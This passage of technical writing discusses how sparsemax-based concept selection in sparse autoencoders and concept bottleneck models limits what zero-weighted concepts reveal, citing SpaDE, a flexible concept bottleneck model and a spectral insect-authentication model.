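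Wang and colleagues interpret the number of active concepts as a sign of how complex an input is. But this number depends on how close the highest scores are to one another, and therefore also on the scale of the scores the autoencoder has learned. A zero for a concept means that the reconstruction leaves it out, which does not prove that the original model ignored it.

A broader reason for caution is that the function an autoencoder uses to select concepts limits which concepts it can find, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*. Their SpaDE design applies sparsemax to the negative squared distances between a hidden state and a set of learned reference points, so only nearby concepts become active. When no straight line could separate an artificial cluster from the rest, SpaDE had a unit that identified it perfectly (an F1 score of 1), while conventional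 units reached at most 0.5. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts and can split one concept into overly narrow pieces, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that it is best for every model.

Other designs apply sparsemax closer to the prediction. The *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) classifies inputs through named concepts and uses sparsemax with a learned temperature to set how many concepts each prediction uses. *Batch-Invariant Spectral Intelligence for Robust and Explainable Insect Authentication* (2026) applies sparsemax to wavelengths in spectral measurements of insects, and wavelengths with zero weight are excluded from later computation. A zero is more informative in that design than in a transformer's attention head, because no later layer can recover the excluded measurement. The measurement could still affect the result if the network used it to compute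 the scores.
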